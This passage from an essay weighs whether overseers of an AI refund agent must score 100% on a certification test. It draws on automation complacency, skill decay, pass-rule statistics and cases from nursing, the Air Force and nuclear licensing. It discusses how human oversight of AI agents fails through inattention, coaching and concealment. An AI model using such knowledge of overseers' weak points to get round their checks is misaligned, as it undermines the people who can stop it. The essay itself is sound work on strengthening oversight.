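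Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They found complacency mainly where people had several tasks competing for their attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice didn't overcome it. Neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. The mammogram study described earlier, in which wrong AI suggestions also misled experienced radiologists, fits this pattern.

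Seeing an automated aid fail seems to reduce complacency more than a warning does. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others, but they still didn't check everything they should have.

Hunter and colleagues propose reliance drills, which would give users of current AI systems the same kind of experience. Even if a drill made overseers more careful, the effect might not last. An overseer who catches three seeded errors in training and then sees 10,000 correct refunds has seen the agent be right far more often than wrong.

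A short examination is poorly suited to detecting complacency, which develops over weeks of uneventful work. People who will later become complacent can look the same during the examination as those who won't.

### Ability and attention in the Tempe crash

The operator in the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe could probably do the job but wasn't doing it when it mattered. Uber had trained her to watch the road and take over if the automated car made a mistake, and its rules forbade her to use a phone while driving, but she spent much of the trip looking down at her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the pedestrian or at least reduce the force of the impact.

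The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also found that Uber's weak supervision contributed. Managers could review recordings of the operators at work but rarely did. Uber had earlier put two people in each test car and then removed one of them, which gave the remaining operator more to do and left nobody to notice if her attention drifted. The investigators also criticised Uber for having no adequate way to deal with complacency among its operators.

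A simple calculation shows why passing a takeover test wouldn't have been enough. Suppose an overseer correctly handles 95% of faults when watching the screen, but is watching only 60% of the time, and misses any fault that appears when they aren't. If faults are equally likely at any time, the overseer handles

0.95 × 0.60 = 57% of them.

Raising the first figure to 100% through more training would bring the total to only 60%. Raising attention from 60% to 90%, through shorter shifts or fewer competing tasks, would bring it to 85.5%. The examination measures only the first figure, so an employer would improve results more by raising attention than by making the examination harder.

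The figures are invented, and real overseers don't miss everything when they look away. They may hear an alarm, or a slow fault may still be there when they look back. Both make the job depend less on constant attention. A supervisor can also detect inattention from very short review times before an accident happens.

### How quickly unused skills fade

An overseer may also lose an ability through lack of practice after the test has measured it correctly, as Bainbridge's irony of automation implies. Someone who halted the agent perfectly in January may not have used the control again by December.

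In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles on how skills fade without use. They found almost no loss immediately after training, but after more than a year without use, average performance had dropped by 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that drop puts the average person at about the 8th percentile of people who have just finished training. The figure is an average across many kinds of task, so it is a poor forecast for any particular job.

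The loss was smaller for physical tasks than for mental ones. *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit* (2014), which Casner also worked on, found something similar among airline pilots. They could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well despite using automation. Whether they kept the mental skills needed for flying by hand seemed to depend on how actively they supervised the automation.

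Pressing the stop button is the physical part of an AI overseer's job and probably the last skill they forget. They are more likely to forget how to work out which refunds are affected, choose between a block and a full halt, and deal with half-finished payments. An employer that checks only whether staff can still find the button will therefore overestimate how much they remember.

Asking overseers to describe the procedure has a similar weakness. Yang, Yen and colleagues (2012) reviewed studies of health workers trained in advanced resuscitation and found that both knowledge and skills declined within six months to a year, with skills declining faster. A nurse could therefore still answer questions about resuscitation correctly after becoming worse at doing it. This is a good reason for a pass to expire and for the renewal test to be practical.

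### What a pass can predict

A pass is good evidence that, around the date of the test, the candidate could handle faults like those in the test when expecting one. It is weaker evidence that they can handle faults that look different, or the same faults when they occur without warning, and it weakens further with each month the overseer doesn't use the skill. It provides very little evidence about whether the overseer will be paying attention on the job.

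Failing is usually more informative than passing. The examination gives candidates several advantages they won't have at work, so someone who can't stop the agent in the examination is unlikely to manage it on the job. The experiment by Landman, Groen and colleagues fits this reasoning, since none of their 20 pilots met more criteria when surprised than when prepared. The main exception is a candidate who fails from nerves because their job depends on the result, a pressure the volunteers in the experiment didn't face. The examiner can allow for this by offering a practice session or a second attempt with a new scenario.

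Testing is still useful despite the evidence from pilots, because it can screen out people who can't do the task even when they expect it. Suppose 20 people apply to oversee the refund agent. Four can't halt it even when they know a fault is coming. Another four can, but would fail at work because of surprise or wandering attention. The remaining 12 would cope in both settings. If the retailer authorised everyone, 60% of its overseers would be reliable. A sound test would remove the first four, so 12 of the remaining 16, or 75%, would be reliable.

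The test worked even though a quarter of the people who passed would still fail when needed. Nobody can tell from the results which four, so the retailer has to guard against failure by any of the 16, with automatic limits, payment delays and supervisors who check how people work. If it took the passes as a reason to remove any of these safeguards, as Uber removed its second operator, its oversight could easily end up worse than before the test.

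## What a perfect score proves, in numbers

A company that demands 100% from its overseers could mean one of four things:

- Every overseer passes the test before working alone.
- Each candidate passes every item on the test.
- Each candidate passes every critical task but may make ordinary mistakes elsewhere.
- An authorised overseer never fails at work.

Requiring every overseer to pass is a staffing rule about who may work alone, and it can be used with any pass mark. If the retailer authorises only people who score at least 60%, all of its overseers have passed, and anyone can confirm this by comparing the rota with the list of passes.

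A marking rule can require a perfect result on all items or only on the critical tasks, and the choice determines how many items can fail a candidate. In the five-scenario test for the refund agent, a candidate who needlessly halts the agent during the product recall fails under the all-items rule. The same candidate can still pass if the retailer has marked only the two stop scenarios as critical. The arithmetic is the same for both rules, using only the number of items that can fail a candidate.

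No test can establish that an overseer will never fail. As Chang (2026) explains in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*, a finite run of successes can support the claim that a success rate is at least, say, 99%, but not that it is exactly 100%. The difference matters over a career because someone who handles 99% of faults has only a 37% chance of handling 100 in a row.

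### How much a run of successes proves

Call each graded fault a trial, and let p be the probability that the candidate handles it correctly. Assume for now that p is the same in every trial and that one result doesn't affect the next. The chance of two successes in a row is p × p, and the chance of a perfect score over n trials is

p^n.

A candidate with p = 0.90 therefore gets a perfect score on a five-trial test 59% of the time.

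The examiner has to work backwards, because they know the score but not p. The usual method is to look for the lowest p that is reasonably compatible with the result. If p^n is below 0.05, a candidate with that p would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score, so the examiner rules that p out. Setting p^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% lower bound:

p = 0.05^(1/n).

| Successes in a row | 95% lower bound on p |
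|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.86 |
| 59 | 0.95 |
| 299 | 0.99 |
| 2,995 | 0.999 |

A perfect score on five trials is thus compatible with a candidate who mishandles 45% of such faults, though most people who score five out of five are probably much better than that. The 95% means that the method sets the bound too high for a given candidate at most 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that this candidate is above the bound, because that also depends on what the examiner knew beforehand.

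The same problem arises in surgery. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, looked at published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations that reported no deaths or lost limbs from major blood vessel injuries. The upper limit on the risk still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the number of patients in the series. The researchers recommend the rule of three, a shortcut that puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3 ÷ n after n trials without a failure. For 20 trials it gives 15%, close to the exact 14%.

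An imperfect score on a long test can be stronger evidence than a perfect score on a short one. *Computation of Reliability Statistics for Success-Failure Experiments* (Joshi, 2023) tabulates the bound for tests with some failures. With 20 trials, one miss lowers the bound from 86.1% to 78.4%. One miss in 40 trials gives 88.7%, which is higher than the bound for a perfect score on 20 trials.

Whether a company can run enough trials depends on the task. If each trial is a half-hour scenario in which the candidate has to stop the agent, 59 of them take about 30 hours. Demonstrating the 0.1% failure rate that Sherry and Bashatah propose would take 2,995 scenarios and nearly 1,500 hours. Testing with seeded errors is much faster. If one output in ten is wrong and each output takes 15 seconds to check, a candidate can face 59 errors in about two and a half hours, though the examiner still needs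 a separate limit on false alarms. A company can therefore collect fairly strong evidence about whether a candidate notices and overrides bad outputs, but will usually have only a few trials of stopping the agent.

### False passes and false fails

A pass rule can go wrong in two ways. A false pass authorises someone below the required standard, and a false fail rejects someone who meets it. Suppose the retailer wants overseers who handle at least 90% of faults. The table gives the probability that candidates of different ability pass a 20-trial test under three rules:

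| Candidate's p | 20 of 20 | At least 19 of 20 | At least 18 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 82% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 0.95 | 36% | 74% | 92% |
| 0.80 | 1.2% | 6.9% | 21% |

The candidate with p = 0.95 is good enough but has a 64% chance of failing under the perfect-score rule. Allowing one miss cuts that chance to 26%, but it also raises the chance of wrongly passing the candidate with p = 0.80 from 1.2% to 6.9%.

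If 100 people apply, 80 of them competent (p = 0.95) and 20 weak (p = 0.80), the perfect-score rule would pass about 29 of the competent candidates and usually none of the weak ones. The 19-of-20 rule would pass about 59 competent candidates and one or two weak ones. The retailer would therefore get about 30 more competent overseers and roughly one more weak one under the 19-of-20 rule. Whether it should accept that depends on how much damage the weak overseer could do.

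Changing the pass mark reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the examiner needs a longer test. De Gruijter (1985), in *Test Length and Accuracy of Pass/Fail Decisions in CRM*, shows this for mastery tests, which decide whether someone has reached a set standard. The examiner chooses an indifference zone, a range of ability in which either decision would be acceptable. In his example, the zone runs from 65% to 85%. With 8 items and a pass mark of 7, a candidate at the bottom of the zone passes 17% of the time and one at the top fails 34% of the time. With 19 items and a pass mark of 15, the two rates are 15% and 14%.

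A perfect-score rule on the same 19 items would pass the weaker candidate about 3 times in 10,000, but would fail the stronger one 95% of the time. De Gruijter's method sets the pass mark to minimize the larger of the two error rates, which makes sense if the errors are about equally serious. A company that considers a false pass far worse would set the mark higher.

Even a very good candidate can fail a long perfect-score test. A company might require 299 successes in a row to demonstrate p = 0.99, but Chang's figures imply that a candidate with p = 0.995, comfortably above that standard, would pass only 22% of the time.

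When most candidates are competent, a test can fail more people wrongly than correctly. Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, studied 147 medical students in Heidelberg who had to pass two written exams and a practical one. Using a statistical model, they estimated that 2.3% of the students were below the standard in at least one part. Requiring a pass in every part would catch 82% of these students, but only 36% of those who failed would be below the standard. There were so many more competent students that even a small error rate among them produced most of the fails.

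### What retakes do

A candidate who fails by bad luck deserves another attempt, but retakes also give weak candidates more chances to be lucky. If the probability of a perfect score is p^n and the candidate's ability doesn't change, the probability of passing at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p^n)^k.

| Perfect-score test | Candidate's p | First attempt | Within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
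| 5 trials | 0.95 | 77% | 99% |
| 5 trials | 0.80 | 33% | 70% |
| 20 trials | 0.95 | 36% | 74% |
| 20 trials | 0.80 | 1.2% | 3.4% |

The five-trial test stops two-thirds of the weaker candidates on a single attempt, but most of them pass if allowed three attempts. Retakes weaken the 20-trial test much less. Compared with a single attempt under the 19-of-20 rule, three attempts at a perfect score give a candidate with p = 0.95 about the same chance of passing, and a candidate with p = 0.80 half the chance. Allowing three attempts requires up to 60 trials per person instead of 20.

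The Heidelberg students could retake each part twice. Möltner and colleagues estimate that the retakes would raise the share of below-standard students who eventually pass from 17% to 53%, assuming the students learned nothing in between. They would also reduce the share of competent students who fail from 3.5% to 0.2%.

People do learn between attempts. In *Resitting a high-stakes postgraduate medical examination on multiple occasions*, McManus and Ludka (2012) analysed 70,856 attempts by 39,335 doctors at the first part of a British examination for physicians, which set no limit on retakes. Performance was still improving at the tenth attempt, and in the practical part it improved up to the sixth. The 70% figure for the five-trial test therefore holds only for people who don't improve, and some who pass later will have become competent in the meantime.

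Even if candidates learn between attempts, luck plays a larger role with each extra attempt. Candidates may also see the same material again, a problem that *When another assessment attempt is bad for progress* describes for examinations that reuse questions from a bank. McManus and Ludka suggest considering a higher pass mark at each attempt instead of a fixed limit on attempts. The pass mark can't rise above a perfect score, but the company could lengthen the test each time. If the first attempt has 5 trials, the second 10 and the third 20, a candidate with p = 0.80 passes within three attempts 41% of the time, compared with 70% if every attempt has 5 trials. A candidate with p = 0.95 still passes 94% of the time.

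Examiners should also keep the results of failed attempts. A candidate who gets three out of five twice and then five out of five has a perfect score on the certificate, but has handled 11 of 15 faults, or 73%.

### Where the simple model breaks down

The formulas assume that trials are independent, that p stays constant, and that the examiner marks every trial correctly. Real tests violate all three assumptions, some of them badly.

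Trials that resemble one another are not independent. Suppose there are five equally common kinds of refund fault, and a candidate always handles four of them and never handles the fifth, so p = 0.80 across all faults. If the examiner draws 20 faults at random, the candidate gets a perfect score 1.2% of the time, as the formula predicts. If the examiner picks one kind of fault at random and repeats it 20 times, the candidate gets a perfect score 80% of the time, because the 20 trials provide no more information than one. If the examiner includes all five kinds, the candidate always fails.

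The example also shows that p can mean different things. In *Determining the length of a criterion-referenced test*, Wilcox (1980) distinguishes between the probability that someone gets a typical item right and the probability that they have acquired a typical skill, and argues that a test designer has to choose between them before setting the test's length. Passing 59 repeats of a missing-receipt fault may demonstrate that a candidate handles missing receipts correctly at least 95% of the time, but it doesn't test whether they can handle duplicate refunds.

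Differences in difficulty matter less when the pass mark allows some mistakes. De Gruijter compared nine items drawn at random from a pool with nine drawn three each from easy, medium and hard groups. Balancing the difficulty changed the two error rates by only about one percentage point each. Under a perfect-score rule, however, one very hard item can decide the result. A candidate who averages 95% over 20 equally difficult scenarios gets a perfect score 36% of the time. If the candidate instead has a 99% chance on 19 of the scenarios and a 19% chance on the last, the average is still 95%, but they get a perfect score only 16% of the time.

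Practice can change p during the test. A candidate who is unfamiliar with the controls may do badly in the first two scenarios and well in the rest, and a perfect-score rule will fail them. A few ungraded trials at the start would reduce this problem. Practice before the test is harder to deal with. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) notes that engineers who accept a product only if it has no failures may have to assume that its developers have already tuned it to pass. A training course can do the same to people. If instructors rehearse the kinds of fault that usually appear in the test, p will be higher in the test than it is for faults in general. More trials wouldn't reveal this difference or how the candidate copes with surprise.

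Examiners' mistakes matter more under a perfect-score rule because marking a single correct response as wrong is enough to fail someone. If an examiner marks 1% of correct responses as wrong, a candidate who never makes a mistake will still fail a 20-trial test 18% of the time. Overlooking mistakes helps weak candidates. If the examiner overlooks half of the mistakes made by someone with p = 0.80, that person's apparent success rate is 90%, and their chance of a perfect score rises from 1.2% to 12%. A task that is impossible to fail, like two that the NRC's auditors found, adds a success to the score but provides no evidence of competence.

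### Getting by with fewer trials

A fixed number of trials wastes time on candidates whose ability is obvious early. In sequential testing, the examiner decides after each trial whether to pass the candidate, fail them or continue. The simplest case is a perfect-score test that ends at the first miss. With 20 trials planned, a candidate with p = 0.80 would take about five on average, but anyone who passes still has to complete all 20.

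The statistician Abraham Wald developed a more flexible version in the 1940s, which Chang recommends when the choice is between two specified success rates. Suppose the retailer wants to tell candidates with p = 0.95 from those with p = 0.80 and accepts a 5% risk of each kind of error. The examiner keeps a running ratio that starts at 1 and shows how much better the results fit the stronger candidate than the weaker one:

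- After a success, multiply the ratio by 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or 1.1875.
- After a miss, multiply it by 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 0.25.
- Pass the candidate when the ratio reaches 19, which is 0.95 ÷ 0.05, and fail them when it falls to 1 ÷ 19.

A candidate who makes no mistakes passes after 18 trials, and one who misses once needs 26 successes to pass. A candidate who misses three of the first ten trials fails. By Wald's approximation, which is slightly low, the test averages about 28 trials for a candidate with p = 0.95 and about 19 for one with p = 0.80. A fixed-length test with the same limits on error needs 50 trials and allows up to five misses.

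The examiner has to set the stopping rule in advance. The bound of 0.05^(1/n) doesn't apply when someone is tested until they produce a good run, which isn't sequential testing in this sense. A candidate with p = 0.80 who is allowed to keep trying will get five successes in a row after about ten trials on average. Chang notes that if the results influence when testing ends, the examiner needs bounds that remain valid at any stopping point.

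Lewis and Sheehan (1990), in *Using Bayesian Decision Theory to Design a Computerized Mastery Test*, instead applied Bayesian decision theory to tests of variable length. The examiner combines the results so far with what they already believed, and chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. This lets the examiner specify how much worse a false pass is than a false fail.

Earlier evidence can also shorten the test. A Bayesian examiner expresses it as a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of p was before the test. If every value from 0 to 1 was equally plausible, 28 successes in a row make it 95% probable that p is at least 0.90. Suppose the candidate has already caught 15 out of 15 seeded errors during supervised work. If those errors were as hard as the ones in the test, the examiner can count them in full, and the candidate needs only 13 more successes. If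 they were easier, the examiner might count each as half a trial, and the candidate needs 20 more.

Other candidates' results can also be evidence of a candidate's ability. Hambleton and Novick's *Toward an Integration of Theory and Method for Criterion-Referenced Tests* proposed using the results of a candidate's group to estimate that candidate's ability more accurately, which has a similar effect to lengthening the test. In the earlier example, where 80% of applicants have p = 0.95 and the rest have p = 0.80, about 10% of those who get a perfect score on five trials are weak candidates. If half the applicants were weak, about 30% would be. A perfect score is therefore better evidence when it comes from a course whose graduates have mostly been good.

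The reliability of this reasoning depends on the prior. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) discuss a new contrast agent for medical imaging that has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the risk at 1.8%, but a prior based on experience with an older agent lowers it to 0.11%. They also found that priors meant to be neutral gave very different answers when there had been no failures, so an examiner can't solve the problem by choosing a neutral prior.

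The retailer risks judging a candidate competent mostly because of an optimistic prior. An examiner who is already confident in a candidate could justify a test of three or four trials, which almost anyone would pass. The retailer should therefore set the prior before the test, using recorded results such as seeded errors caught at work, and should count the candidate's earlier misses as well as successes.

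## The case for and against a perfect score

A perfect score on a short test is weak evidence of competence, but a company may still have good reasons to require one, mostly to do with what a lower pass mark would allow. A candidate who failed to halt the agent in the exam could still pass and be overseeing it alone a few days later.

### The case for the bar

Supporters of requiring a perfect score can point out that, to halt the refund agent, an overseer only has to stop it, hold the queue, and list the payments sent, held and pending. None of these steps is difficult, and anyone suited to the job can practise until they get them all right, so someone who still leaves one out probably hasn't finished learning.

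Missing a stop also does far more harm than failing a good candidate. The malfunctioning refund agent loses €2,000 a minute, and an AI system that controls machinery could kill someone. A candidate who fails by bad luck needs some more training time and another examination. If the difference is that large, the company should accept many false fails to avoid a single false pass.

Any lower pass mark also means authorising people whom an examiner has just watched fail part of the test. Suppose a candidate halts the agent but forgets to hold the queue, and the retailer authorises them anyway because they scored 90%. If they forget again at work, the retailer will have evidence in its own files that it knew about the weakness.

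Finally, a perfect-score requirement is hard to negotiate down. Once a company accepts one miss, a manager who is short of staff can ask why it doesn't accept two.

### How far these arguments go

The point about simple, learnable actions holds for fixed procedures, because everyone agrees on the right steps in advance and an examiner can fairly expect all of them. But overseers also have to judge ambiguous outputs. When refunds suddenly rise to eight a minute, the cause might be a product recall or a malfunction, and experienced colleagues looking at the same records may disagree. Requiring candidates to get every such case right partly tests whether they think like the person who wrote the answers.

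A perfect-score requirement also encourages candidates to flag ambiguous outputs too readily, because a single missed error will fail them. In the signal detection example, an overseer who went from catching 90% of errors to 99% raised about four times as many false alarms. An examiner can counter this incentive by limiting false alarms too.

In most stop scenarios, the candidate must judge whether the agent has malfunctioned and, if so, follow a procedure to halt it. An examiner can require every step of the procedure but assess the judgement differently, for example over many cases. A single score for the whole scenario doesn't show which part went wrong.

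The serious harm a failure can cause is a good reason to make false passes rare, but a perfect score on five trials doesn't achieve that. A longer test would, and an automatic limit would protect the company even when the overseer fails. The harm also varies between tasks, so a standard that makes sense for a runaway agent may be excessive for a single €50 refund.

The argument against authorising someone who has just failed a test item is harder to answer. One miss can be bad luck, since a candidate who handles 95% of faults will usually miss at least one in a test of 20. But if the candidate couldn't find the stop control, good marks elsewhere don't make up for it, and the retailer shouldn't let them work alone until they can find it.

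Even so, the bar rarely keeps such a person out for long, because most schemes allow retakes, and a candidate who fails may pass the following week. The company is often choosing between making the candidate repeat the whole test and making them practise and repeat only the part they missed. The NRC expects something like the second option even for people who pass, because the plant company has to decide whether a successful candidate who showed weaknesses needs more training.

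### Drug calculations in nursing

The 2018 *Standards for pre-registration nursing programmes* from the UK's Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC) require every programme to include a health numeracy assessment, covering the calculation of medicines, that students must pass with 100%. Universities run the assessments, and the standards don't limit the number of attempts.

Dose calculations suit a strict pass mark because each has one right answer. If a patient needs 75 mg of a drug that comes as 50 mg in 2 ml, the nurse must draw up 3 ml. A misplaced decimal point would give the patient ten times too much or too little, so even one error in ten calculations is too many.

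The same score can still mean different things at different universities, because the rule sets the pass mark but not the difficulty of the test. A short test on tablet doses is much easier than a long one that includes infusion rates, and a student who passes on the fifth attempt gets the same 100% as one who passes on the first.

Research on nurses' calculation skills is of limited help in judging the 100% pass requirement. In *Patient safety* (McMullan, Jones and Lea, 2010), 92% of 229 nursing students and 89% of 44 registered nurses failed a drug calculation test. This suggests that many people already doing the job would struggle with a strict test, but it doesn't show what happens when a regulator introduces one.

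It is also unclear how much harm better arithmetic would prevent. Wright (2010) reviewed the literature in *Do calculation errors by nurses cause medication errors in clinical practice?* and found too little evidence to conclude that poor calculation skills cause medication errors. A nurse can calculate a dose correctly and still give the drug to the wrong patient. Neither study compared patient safety before and after the 100% requirement, so its effect on patients remains unclear.

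### Emergency procedures in the US Air Force

The US Air Force also requires a perfect score on a narrow set of items. Its flight manuals print the most urgent emergency steps in bold type, and pilots call them "boldface". Aircrew memorize these steps and must score 100% on a written test of them, whereas 85% is enough on the general knowledge examinations. Anyone who fails can study and retake the test, but can't fly until they pass.

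Exact recall makes sense here because the steps are few, their order can matter, and a pilot with an engine on fire has no time to look them up. The Air Force requires it only for these steps, not the whole manual. A company could likewise require overseers to memorise the few steps for halting an AI system that they must know without looking, though it would have to change the list whenever an update moved the controls.

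Since recall doesn't guarantee performance, as the surprise stalls showed, the Air Force also assesses how aircrew handle emergencies in a simulator or aircraft.

No one seems to have published a comparison of accident rates with and without the 100% rule. The case for the rule is based on the nature of the task, which is reasonable, but a company can't use it to estimate how many accidents a similar rule would prevent.

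### The cheating at Malmstrom

In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that officers who operated nuclear missiles at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to a monthly proficiency test. About 100 officers eventually came under investigation.

The formal pass mark was 90%. Deborah Lee James, then Secretary of the Air Force, said the officers cheated because they felt they needed 100%, rather than just a pass, since commanders used the scores to decide whom to promote. An officer who passed with 95% could still see the result as a failure.

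The Air Force's investigation, released that March, put much of the blame on leaders who had overemphasized perfect scores. The Air Force removed nine officers from leadership positions at the base, although none had taken part in the cheating. It also began grading the tests as pass or fail. An officer who scored 91% now got the same result as one who scored 100%, which reduced the pressure to be perfect without changing the formal standard.

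The Malmstrom case is good evidence that demanding perfection can lead people to hide what they don't know, but it is weaker evidence against a formal pass mark of 100%. With that pass mark, everyone who passes has the same score, so a commander can't use the scores to rank them. People may instead feel pressure to pass at all, or to pass on the first attempt if the employer records how many attempts each person needed.

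The form of the test also mattered, because officers could text each other the answers to written questions. A candidate can't copy the act of halting an agent that way, but a colleague can still tell them which fault to expect. The NRC's ban on reusing scenarios on later days addresses the same weakness.

### How the nuclear regulator grades a miss

A reactor operator could cause far more damage than a refund overseer, yet the NRC doesn't require operators to get a perfect score, even on critical tasks. In the simulator test, examiners score each candidate from 0 to 3 on rating factors such as diagnosing the state of the plant or handling the controls. An ordinary mistake usually takes 1 point off a factor, a significant mistake takes 2, and a missed critical task takes all 3.

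Causing an avoidable reactor shutdown or an unplanned power change of more than 10% is a significant mistake, but reducing power in a controlled way as a precaution isn't. This distinction matters because a candidate who feared losing points for any unnecessary action might wait too long before doing something sensible.

The factors are grouped into broader competencies, and a candidate normally needs a grade above 1.8 out of 3 in each. In the worksheets from the NRC's 2020 draft, each of a reactor operator's four competencies has three factors with nearly equal weights. If a candidate misses one critical task and does everything else in that competency perfectly, the grade is about

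(0 + 3 + 3) ÷ 3 = 2.0,

which is still a pass. One ordinary mistake on another factor in the same competency lowers the grade to about 1.7, and the candidate fails. The rule therefore forgives a single critical miss only if the candidate makes almost no other mistakes in that area. Mistakes in communication cost fewer points, but a candidate who misses more than one critical task fails whatever the points say.

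Examiners may also recommend failing a candidate who has enough points to pass but made a mistake with serious safety consequences. They may recommend passing a candidate who lacks the points if the candidate's several mistakes had little or no effect on safety. In both cases, the examiner has to justify the recommendation in writing, and the regional office needs written agreement from the NRC's operator licensing programme office.

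The same principle applies to single tasks outside the simulator scenarios. A candidate who completes a task can still fail it if their answers afterwards show a severe lack of understanding. A perfect-score requirement based only on correct results would miss this.

This system addresses the worry about authorising someone who has just been seen to fail, because a single miss can disqualify a candidate if it is bad enough. But examiners have to use judgement, and two of them may judge the same miss differently. A company with one examiner and no second office to check the decision would have less protection against favouritism, so it might reasonably prefer a stricter rule.

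### The stricter rule that the NRC dropped

The NRC nearly adopted a 100% bar for critical tasks. Under its November 2020 draft, a candidate who missed a single critical task would have failed the simulator test, unless the miss concerned communication.

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, objected that nobody had shown the existing grading to be inadequate, and that a single error didn't automatically fail a candidate in any other part of the examination. Its comments appear in *CPNPP Comments on Draft Revision 12 of NUREG-1021*, a submission from Comanche Peak, a nuclear plant in Texas.

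NEI also cited a test in which the NRC regraded 417 earlier candidates under the draft rules. This produced 11 more failures and one more pass, raising the failure rate by 2.4 percentage points. NEI expected the real increase to be larger because the draft also narrowed the definition of critical tasks, so exam writers would have to write longer and more complicated scenarios to include the required two.

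NEI argues that the extra failures would remove competent operators and cost the industry money without making the public safer. NEI represents companies that pay for the training and need the staff. The regrading identified 11 people who would have failed but doesn't show whether they were competent. Following their later work could have helped show this. Without that evidence, the regrading doesn't establish that the stricter rule would have removed competent operators or that it would have caught dangerous ones.

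Another objection was that examination authors would stop marking some tasks as critical if one miss meant automatic failure. At some plants, for example, a candidate had to shut the reactor down by hand if a second control rod drifted out of position, because the resulting pattern of rods might damage the fuel. Authors treated this as a critical task, but NEI predicted that they would leave such tasks off the list because the damage was only a possibility and the penalty would seem too severe.

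NEI also worried about how crews would work together. Examiners grade a candidate's mistake as though nobody had corrected it, so under the draft rule a candidate could fail over a task the crew completed successfully. NEI expected more appeals and said that crew members might challenge one another less. At an earlier meeting, industry representatives had asked the NRC to let crew members correct each other's communication without losing points. NRC staff replied that their draft matched existing practice.

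The NRC dropped its proposal to fail candidates automatically for missing one critical task. Scheetz (2021) reports in *Summary of May 13, 2021, Public Meeting with Industry Operator Licensing Representatives* that the staff received 124 comments from 12 submitters and followed most of their recommendations. Examiners would again deduct 3 points for a missed critical task. The staff added a rule that candidates who miss two or more critical tasks fail, and restored the examiner's power to recommend failure for one mistake with serious consequences. The draft had removed that power because a single missed critical task would already have meant failure.

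In the first two years under the final rules, the NRC's review found 27 significant mistakes in addition to the 11 missed critical tasks. The pass rate for operating tests was 99.7%, compared with 99.6% earlier. Over nearly the same period, 883 people took 74 examinations. If each of the 11 misses came from a different candidate who otherwise passed, the draft rule would have failed roughly another 1% of candidates.

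That increase is small compared with the number of failures a perfect-score requirement can cause on a long test. Reactor operator candidates train for a long time, and the rule covers only a handful of critical tasks. A company that applied the same rule to less prepared candidates, or to every item on its test, would see far more failures.

The review can't settle the other predictions. It found no requests to reconsider a grade involving a critical or significant mistake, but nobody had failed automatically for a single critical miss. Examiners might also have marked fewer tasks as critical if the penalty had been harsher.

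### Why the cause of an error matters

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes another approach to assessing whether people can use a medical device safely. Its 2016 guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, defines a critical task as one where a mistake could seriously harm someone. Manufacturers test the device with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, such as nurses or patients at home.

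The FDA doesn't set a minimum success rate for a device to be acceptable. It expects the manufacturer to investigate each use error on a critical task, including by asking the participant what happened, and then decide whether a design change could reduce the risk. One error could reveal a serious defect even if the other 14 participants succeeded, while another might involve a risk that can't practically be reduced further.

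With so few people, a percentage would be an imprecise estimate of the true success rate. Even if all 15 succeed, the 95% lower bound on that rate is only about 82%. Knowing why one person failed can be more useful than knowing the score.

Suppose 15 trained overseers try to halt the refund agent, and two of them press a button that pauses only new customer requests instead of the stop button. The pass rate is 87%, which would fail a 100% requirement but meet an 80% one. In either case, the retailer can't learn from the score alone that the two buttons look alike. If it retrains the two people and leaves the screen as it is, someone else will probably make the same mistake.

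The FDA's method doesn't replace an examination, because it evaluates a device rather than a particular person's readiness to work alone. But an examiner can investigate failures in the same way. A candidate who misunderstood the agent needs more training, while one whose stop button froze needs working equipment and another attempt. A company can do this and keep a strict pass mark, as long as it looks for the cause of each fail before deciding what to do with the candidate.

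### Side effects of the bar

Opponents of requiring a perfect score predict that the people who write, take and administer the tests will adapt to the requirement, sometimes in ways that make oversight worse. The evidence for these effects varies.

The clearest evidence, from Malmstrom, is of concealment. AI overseers could also conceal mistakes outside the examination. An overseer who expects to lose their authorisation over one missed error has a reason to correct the record quietly or blame the agent. The company would then lose the information it needs to fix a confusing screen. Employers can reduce this pressure by using results only to decide who may work alone and what training each person needs, not for promotions or bonuses. Independent examiners and new scenarios would make cheating harder, but they wouldn't make people more willing to report their mistakes at work.

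Evidence that a strict bar makes tests easier is weaker. NEI's control rod example describes a believable incentive, and the NRC's auditors did find two critical tasks that nobody could fail. But those tasks came from tests under the more lenient final rule, so easy tests evidently occur without a 100% bar, and the auditors didn't attribute either task to pressure for higher pass rates. Besides having someone try to fail each task, a company can require a written reason for removing one from the critical list.

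Coaching is likely wherever people know roughly what a test contains, though none of these cases shows how much a 100% bar adds to it. Coaching does no harm when the test covers everything the person needs to know. The Air Force, for example, wants pilots who have rehearsed every boldface step. But an overseer also has to recognise unfamiliar faults, so the retailer needs to vary the faults in its test even if the halt procedure stays the same.

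The regrading of 417 candidates supports the prediction that a stricter rule would fail more people, but nobody measured whether the extra failures would have left plants short of operators. For a company with few overseers, a shortage could cancel out the benefit of the stricter test. Suppose the test raises the share of faults that overseers handle while watching the screen from 95% to 99%. Because fewer people pass, those who do work longer shifts, and the share of time they spend watching falls from 90% to 75%. They now handle

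0.99 × 0.75 = 74% of faults,

down from about 86%. The figures are invented, and the company could avoid the problem by training more candidates or running fewer agents until enough of them pass. If it keeps all the agents running and stretches the remaining staff, the stricter examination will have made its oversight worse.

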